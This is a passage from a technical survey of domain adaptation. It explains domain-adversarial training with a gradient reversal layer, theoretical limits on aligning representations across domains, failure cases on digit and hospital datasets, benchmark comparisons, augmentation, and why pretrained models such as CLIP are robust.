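Distance and error are perfectly correlated here. If other sites follow the same pattern, someone could use the distance to decide which site most needs labelled photographs. But correcting the lighting would reduce the distance at every site without changing the classifier's predictions. A site with unusual lighting and common animals also would not fit the pattern, because it would have a large distance but low error.

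A correlation is also weaker evidence when it rests on few separate shifts, and a test can have many more target domains than separate shifts. To test their monitoring measure on PACS, Peng and colleagues trained on sketches and split each of the other three styles at random into three parts, which gave nine target domains. Random parts of one style have nearly the same distance and nearly the same error, so the nine points carry little more information than three. If two unrelated, normally distributed quantities have only three values each, their correlation is stronger than 0.9 in either direction 29% of the time. The ImageNet test had 27 target domains, but 25 of them were five types of image corruption, such as blur and snow, at five strengths each. A correlation across these domains partly reflects the strength of the corruption, because stronger blur both changes an image more and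 makes it harder to recognise.

Testing how distance affects error requires an experiment that changes the distance. The 2006 tagging experiment did this on a small scale by changing the representation while keeping the text and labels the same. SCL and the random projection reduced the distance by about the same amount, but SCL lowered the error by 3.7 points, while the random projection raised it by 30.8.

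## Trials of removing domain-variant features or widening the training data

If domain-variant features cause a network's errors in a new domain, removing them from the representation should reduce those errors, because the final classifier can no longer respond to them. Training on data that cover more of the features' range should also help. Researchers have mostly tried these remedies to get better classifiers, but the results also test whether the features cause the errors.

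### Domain-adversarial training

The first remedy comes from the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. Without target labels, a user can lower two of its terms, the source error and the divergence between the domains in the classifier's representation. The joint error λ remains unknown, so these methods rely on it staying small. Structural correspondence learning, an early example for text, built the representation first and then trained the classifier. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) trained both together.

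Their network has three parts. The feature extractor turns an input into a representation. The label predictor computes a label from the representation, and the domain classifier uses the same representation to predict whether the input came from the source or the target. A training step works as follows:

1. The feature extractor computes representations for a batch of inputs, half of them labelled source inputs and half unlabelled target inputs.
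2. The label predictor's weights change so as to lower its loss L_y on the source inputs.
3. The domain classifier's weights change so as to lower its loss L_d on all the inputs.
4. The feature extractor's weights θ change so as to lower L_y and raise L_d:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta} - \kappa\,\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

Here μ is the step size and κ is the weight given to aligning the domains. The only unusual part is the minus sign before κ, which comes from a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. This layer passes representations forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by a negative number during backpropagation. Ganin and Lempitsky introduced it in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014).

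Suppose raising one weight makes the representation depend more on brightness, which helps a little with predicting the label and a lot with telling two cameras apart. The gradient for this weight is −0.5 for the label loss and −0.8 for the domain loss. Training on the label loss alone would raise the weight. With κ = 1, the expression in brackets is −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, so the weight falls and the representation depends less on brightness. With κ = 0.1, the expression is −0.42, so the weight still rises.

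For their image networks, Ganin and colleagues increased κ from 0 towards 1 during training, so that the domain classifier's unreliable early gradients had little influence. In the experiments with reviews, they chose κ by reverse validation. They labelled the target inputs with the adapted classifier, trained a second classifier on those labels, and kept the settings with which the second classifier made the fewest errors on held-out source examples.

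Their justification uses the 2006 form of the bound, which is based on the H-divergence and does not hold in general. It also requires the domain classifier's hypothesis class to include the label predictor's. A domain classifier that does no better than guessing may be too weak to detect the difference between the domains.

### Early results

Ganin and colleagues tested a network with one hidden layer on Amazon reviews of four kinds of products, which gives 12 pairs of source and target. They also tried a representation called mSDA, which others had developed. It uses unlabelled reviews from both domains and learns to reconstruct each review from a version with random parts missing. These are the average target accuracies over the 12 pairs:

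| Input to the network | Ordinary training | Domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | 76.1% | 76.3% |
| mSDA representation | 80.3% | 81.3% |

Adversarial training on the raw features made the domains harder to tell apart, but accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points. mSDA raised accuracy by about 4 points even though it made the domains easier to tell apart, which shows that error can fall without the distance between domains falling. Ganin and colleagues remark that this seems to contradict the theory, but it doesn't strictly do so, because the bound is only an upper limit on the error.

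The gains on images were larger. In one test, the source was MNIST and the target was MNIST-M, which blends MNIST's handwritten digits into patches of colour photographs. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* puts the published accuracies on MNIST-M at above 55% for training on the source alone, above 80% with unlabelled target images and above 95% with target labels. In another test, the source was about 500,000 computer-generated images of numbers and the target was photographs of house numbers. Adversarial training closed almost 80% of the accuracy gap between training on the source and training on labelled target images.

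### When the classes have different shares

Exact alignment forces a classifier to make errors if the proportion of each class differs between the two domains. Suppose 50% of the source reviews and 90% of the target reviews are positive, and the two distributions of representations match exactly. Any classifier using this representation then labels the same share q of reviews positive in both domains. Its source error is at least |q − 0.5| and its target error is at least |0.9 − q|, so the two errors add up to at least 0.4. λ is therefore at least 0.4 in this representation, even if some classifier on the original text made no errors in either domain. A classifier that is perfect on the source mislabels at least 40% of the target reviews.

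If the domains' representations don't match exactly, the share labelled positive can differ between the domains by at most the total variation distance between the representations. A distance of 0.1 would lower the minimum from 0.4 to 0.3.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a related limit. They measure distance with the Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If Y stands for the labels and Z for the representations, and the labels differ more than the representations do, then

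$$\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h) \ge \tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\big)^2$$

The proof uses the triangle inequality. The distance between the true source and target label distributions is at most the sum of the distances from true to predicted source labels, from predicted source to predicted target labels, and from predicted to true target labels. The first and last distances are each at most the square root of the error in that domain. The middle one is at most the distance between the representations, because applying the same classifier to two distributions cannot move them further apart.

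For label shares of 50% and 90%, the distance between the labels is about 0.38, so with matching representations the limit is 0.07. The elementary argument gives 0.4. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem can be far from the best possible limit. They also write that if the label shares differ a lot, aligning the representations while lowering the source error will only increase the target error. The theorem supports the weaker claim that the lowest possible target error rises as the source error falls.

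To test this, they applied domain-adversarial training to pairs drawn from three digit datasets, each with different digit frequencies. Target accuracy rose quickly at first, then slowly declined while source accuracy kept improving. They expected this pattern, but long training could also have lowered target accuracy for other reasons.

### Perfect alignment with useless transfer

Alignment can make a classifier fail on the target even when both domains have the same class proportions. In a one-dimensional example by Zhao and colleagues, the source is uniform on [−1, 0] with the label 1 above −0.5, and the target is uniform on [1, 2] with the label 1 below 1.5. Half of each domain has the label 1, and a classifier that outputs 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors in either. A representation that adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input makes both domains uniform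 on [0, 1], so every measure of distance between them is 0. But the label is now 1 above 0.5 in the source and below 0.5 in the target. A perfect source classifier is therefore wrong on the whole target. Because every classifier is now right in one domain exactly where it is wrong in the other, its two error rates sum to 1, and λ rises from 0 to 1.

Another representation aligns the domains equally well and transfers perfectly. It adds 1 to each source input as before, but replaces each target input x with 2 − x, so the label is 1 above 0.5 in both domains. The source error and the distance between the domains are 0 under both representations, so these measures cannot be used to choose between them. Reverse validation does not help either, because even with the bad representation, the second classifier learns from wrong target labels but still classifies every source input correctly.

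### Lost information and support

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* gives a similar example in which the representation only selects a feature. In terms of animals, suppose cows and camels are equally common in both domains. In the source, all cows stand on sand and all camels on grass, and in the target the reverse is true. A representation that keeps only the shape is perfectly aligned, and so is one that keeps only the ground, because half of the animals in each domain stand on grass. Both allow a source error of 0, but the target error is 0 with shape and 100% with ground.

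The paper also proves why the bound does not reveal this failure. Restricting the classifiers to those that use a given representation leaves fewer to choose from, so the largest change between domains in how often two of them disagree cannot rise, and λ cannot fall. Alignment measurably lowers this change in disagreement, but any rise in λ cannot be measured without target labels. Covariate shift can also hold for the inputs but not for the representation, as happens here when the representation keeps only the ground.

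Matching densities is also stricter than the task requires, since a classifier can work well on the target if the source merely covers it. The paper therefore proposes a distance that counts only regions where source data are thin. Let A be the set of representations where the source density is below a chosen limit τ and the target density is at least as high. Under covariate shift,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \mathbb{E}_S\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[h\text{ is wrong}]\big] + \big(\Pr\nolimits_T[A] - \Pr\nolimits_S[A]\big) + \eta$$

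The weight w is the density ratio where the source density is at least τ, and 1 elsewhere. The last term, η, is the additional target error caused by the same representation having different labels in the two domains. It is 0 if the representation keeps all the information in the input. Otherwise, measuring it requires target labels.

For the two cameras, dark and bright photographs have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in the source domain and 0.2 and 0.8 in the target domain. With τ = 0.05, neither bin counts as thin, and the bound is 0.33, the exact target error. With τ = 0.2, the bright bin counts as thin, which adds a term of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the bound is 0.75. A low τ gives a tighter bound here, but it also allows large weights, which make estimates from small samples unreliable.

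An experiment on digits shows the harm from matching densities. The source contained all ten digits, and the researchers removed more and more digits from the target. Every kind of target image still occurred in the source, so training on the source alone should have done well. Domain-adversarial training did steadily worse as digits were removed, because matching the representations forces some target images to overlap with source images of the missing digits. If three of ten equally common digits are missing and the match is exact, about 30% of the target images must overlap in this way, and a perfect source classifier mislabels them all. With MNIST-M as the target, adversarial training helped when few digits were missing, but eventually did no better than training on the source alone.

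The researchers then kept the aligned representations and trained new classifiers on them with target labels. The new classifiers were almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on labelled target images. So the aligned representations still contained the information about the digits, but alignment had moved target digits to places where the source-trained classifier mislabelled them.

### Whether invariance is necessary or sufficient

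Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, studied a harder task, in which a network trains on several labelled domains and never sees inputs from the target. They split the target error into four parts by measuring four errors in turn:

1. the network's error on its training domains;
2. the target error of a linear classifier refitted to the target's representations;
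3. the target error of one linear classifier fitted to the training domains and the target together;
4. the target error of the classifier that the network actually learned.

If these errors are 2%, 5%, 9% and 30%, the last increase, 21 points, is by far the largest. In that case, the representation holds nearly all the information needed, and some classifier would work in every domain, but training did not find that classifier.

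The first data set was handwritten digits with artificial colours. In each domain every digit had its own colour, and the colours changed from one domain to the next. All the methods, including ordinary training, produced representations that were alike across the training domains. The representations of new domains still differed from these, and the error on new domains was usually above 80%. A linear classifier refitted to a new domain made almost no errors, so the representations still contained the information about the digits.

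One method succeeded by penalising statistical dependence between the representation and the domain. At the right strength, the penalty made the new domain look like the others too, and the error there fell to 9%, the same as on the training domains. A stronger penalty destroyed information about the digits and raised the error again.

The other data set was Camelyon17. Tumours are equally common at each of its five hospitals, so unequal class shares cannot explain a failure of alignment. Galstyan and colleagues found no correlation between invariance and error on this data set. Ordinary training gradually made the network's features more similar across hospitals, and over the same period tumours became harder to separate from healthy tissue in images from new hospitals.

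A linear classifier trained on the frozen representation of a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels had an error of 7.0% on the test hospital, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. The two networks had different designs, so pretraining may not account for the whole difference. But the hospitals were easy to tell apart in the pretrained representation, so the result still shows that a representation can transfer well without being invariant. Invariance also doesn't guarantee good transfer, because two classes can swap positions between domains, as in the one-dimensional example.

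A stricter condition is that the representations within each class have the same distribution in every domain. If this holds, a classifier that is perfect on its training domains is also perfect on the target. Checking the condition requires target labels.

### Comparisons of many methods

Domain-adversarial training and related methods often looked better in their own papers than in independent comparisons. Two collections of data sets from around 2020, DomainBed and WILDS, let researchers compare methods for unseen domains under common rules. Galstyan and colleagues report that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, using DomainBed, found no method that did significantly better on realistic tasks than ordinary training on the pooled data. One reason for the difference is how researchers choose settings. DomainBed's creators warned against using the test domain to choose them, and WILDS provides separate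 validation domains for this. Even these may not help. On Camelyon17, Galstyan and colleagues found practically no correlation between accuracy on the validation hospital and accuracy on the test hospital.

Those comparisons are now several years old, and they tested methods that do not use target inputs. In the 2025 comparison by Jeon and colleagues, simple data augmentation (training on altered copies of the source images) did best overall.

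The results of *MASH-Bench* (Sharma and Sharma, August 2026) at first seem more favourable to adversarial training. The study combined 6,968 incidents from four databases of US mass shootings. Its classifiers sort past incidents by severity, using details such as the location and the attacker's age, and do not predict attacks. The largest database, the Gun Violence Archive, lists five of these details as "Unknown" for every incident. The researchers trained the classifiers on the other three databases and tested them on the archive, measuring recall, the share of the most severe incidents that a classifier flags.

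| Method | Recall on the archive | Change in recall on the other databases |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (many combined decision trees) | 0 | – |
| Covariance alignment | 0 | −0.49 to −0.68 |
| Reweighting | 0 | −0.33 to −0.42 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 0.28 | −0.22 to +0.01 |

The gain of 0.282 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.47. Sharma and Sharma suggest that adversarial training kept some signal because, unlike the other two methods, it does not need the target's features to be informative. They call the result "positive but modest" and note that even the best setting missed more than half of the most severe incidents.

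A recall of 0.28 is little evidence that a classifier can recognise severe incidents. The archive contains only 2 or 11 of the most severe incidents, depending on the definition. Precision, the share of flagged incidents that really are that severe, was 0.19%. Flagging incidents at random would give 0.03% or 0.18%, depending on the definition. When the researchers hid the five missing details in every database, XGBoost without any adaptation reached a recall of 0.745 on the archive because it flagged nearly everything. The choice of model may also explain part of the difference between adversarial training and the other methods, since adversarial training used a neural network and the others used XGBoost.

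The hidden details give more information about the cause. Hiding them reduced recall on the three other databases to zero, from a range of 0.54 to 0.80. Alignment and reweighting cannot restore information that the target lacks.

### Augmentation and more domains

Widening the training data instead makes the errors caused by domain-variant features show up in the training loss. In the classifier with a weight of 0.1 on each of 20 irrelevant features, those weights caused a target error of 49% but practically no source error, so reducing them would barely improve performance on the source data. If a copy of every source example is added with all 20 features raised by 1.5, the same weights misclassify about a quarter of the enlarged training set, and training can greatly reduce that error by shrinking them. This works even if the representation still reveals which domain an example came from.

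An augmentation can also weaken a spurious correlation. Suppose a training set has equally many cows and camels, with 90% of the cows and 10% of the camels on grass. Adding a copy of each photograph with the ground chosen at random lowers the share of cows among animals on grass from 90% to 70%. Randomizing the ground in every photograph would lower it to 50%, and the ground would no longer predict the animal. Copies that preserve the correlation help little, as in the experiment with glasses and picture quality.

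Augmentation covers only the features that someone thought to vary. When Ganin and colleagues generated their images of numbers, they varied the fonts, positions, colours and blur to imitate photographs of house numbers. The largest remaining difference was the background clutter in the real photographs, and a network trained only on the generated images still had a large gap in accuracy on those photographs. Adversarial training closed most of that gap, so augmentation and adversarial training can work together.

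Adding training domains has a similar limit. Galstyan and colleagues trained networks on digits in several colourings, but the networks still failed on new ones. With only a few domains, a network can learn each digit's colours one by one without relying on its shape.

### Broad pretraining and the robustness of CLIP

Pretraining on large and varied collections is the broadest form of this remedy. Peng and colleagues found that it considerably raised average accuracy on new hospitals. But size and variety are not enough by themselves, since the smallest Qwen model still did poorly on financial news.

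One of several proposed explanations for the robustness of CLIP and similar models is that captions teach a model more than class labels do. Results from Peng and colleagues suggest that captions aren't required for this robustness. Networks pretrained on about 21,000 ImageNet classes, without captions, came close to both versions of CLIP on PACS and did better than both on data from new hospitals.

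CLIP may also be robust because its training data included images like those in the tests. CLIP stayed robust in the 2024 study that removed such images from its training data, so close copies are not the main reason. The result is weaker evidence against the possibility that the training data covered the test domains more broadly, because removing the images most similar to a sketch of a cow can leave many sketches of other things. A network could learn from those what sketches have in common and combine it with what it learned about cows from photographs.

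In the distillation experiment by Zhang and colleagues, students trained only on source images did not become as robust as their teachers, which is consistent with wider training data improving robustness.

### Matching the remedies to the explanations

The results for pretraining fit the low-density argument best. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that pretraining helped with the unseen tint but not with the correlated one. A spurious correlation in the labelled data evidently survives pretraining, because the cue still predicts the label in the data used to train the final classifier. The results on Camelyon17 are consistent with this. Tumours are equally common at every hospital in that dataset, so the hospital does not help predict the label, and pretraining could not have helped by breaking a correlation between the two.

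The results of alignment only partly fit the low-density argument. Alignment helped on MNIST-M, where the target images lie entirely outside the source support, and did harm where the source already covered the target. But mSDA reduced the error while making the domains easier to distinguish, and the frozen network did well on new hospitals without any alignment. Alignment is also a poor test of the spurious-correlation explanation, because it acts on features whose distribution changes. For example, if grass appears behind half of the animals in both domains, a domain classifier can't use it to tell the domains apart unless it also considers the animal. The coloured digits fit both explanations, since the colours predicted the digit in training and were also new in the target.

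Augmentation also fits both explanations, because varying a feature at random supplies the missing values and also breaks the feature's link with the label. A fall in the error therefore does not show which change mattered. Nagarajan and colleagues' experiment with greenish pictures of cats and dogs comes closest to separating the two effects. Increasing the number of greenish training pictures helped even though colour was unrelated to the label, but it also weakened the hidden link between the label and the difference between two colour channels.
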